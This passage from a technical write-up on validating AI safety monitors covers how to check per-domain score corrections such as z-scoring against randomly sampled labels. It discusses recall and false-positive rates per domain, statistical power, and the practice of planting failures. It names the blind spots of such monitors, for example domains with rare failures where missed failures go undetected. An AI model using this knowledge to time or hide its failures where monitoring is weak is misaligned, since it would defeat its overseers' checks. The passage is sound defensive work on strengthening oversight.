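The remaining tests compare the monitor's output with labels on runs from ordinary use. One test is to label a random sample of runs from each domain, estimate the failure rate, and calculate how many runs the monitor should flag there. The sample must not depend on the monitor's score, because reviewing only flagged runs would not show which failures the monitor misses.

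A sample of 100 runs from domain A would contain about 30 failures, with a standard error of 4.6. At a recall of 64% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor should flag roughly 20–25% of A's runs. With z-scoring, it flags 6.2%, so the over-correction would be clear from the sample.

In domain B, 100 labels would be much less useful, because with a true failure rate of 2% there is a 13% chance that none of them is a failure. Reliably distinguishing failure rates of 2% and 5% takes about 590 labels in each domain. This test is therefore best at finding domains where the model fails often, which are also where per-domain normalisation does the most harm.

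The labels can be wrong as well. BAITBENCH's two judges disagreed on the coin-flip task enough to change the expected flag rate by more than five percentage points. If labelling is less accurate in one domain than in another, a sound correction may look faulty. The sample also needs replacing after a model update, since failure rates may have changed.

Finally, a developer should report recall and the false-positive rate for each domain alongside the pooled AUROC. In the example, z-scoring raised the pooled AUROC while recall in A fell from 64% to 20%. Recall alone isn't enough, because a score with a large offset can catch nearly every failure while also flagging many benign runs.

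A useful standard for each domain is the raw score's recall at a threshold set for 5% false positives on that domain's benign runs. A correction that only shifts scores should match that recall at the same false-positive rate. In the example, the benign anchor meets this standard and z-scoring does not.

This comparison needs enough failing runs. With 20 failing runs, a measured recall of 64% has a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 85%. That is narrow enough to detect the fall to 20% in A, but not a fall to 55%. At a failure rate of 2%, finding even 20 failures requires about 1,000 labelled runs. In domains with fewer labelled runs, planted failures may be the only practical way to check recall, and the result depends on how realistic they are.
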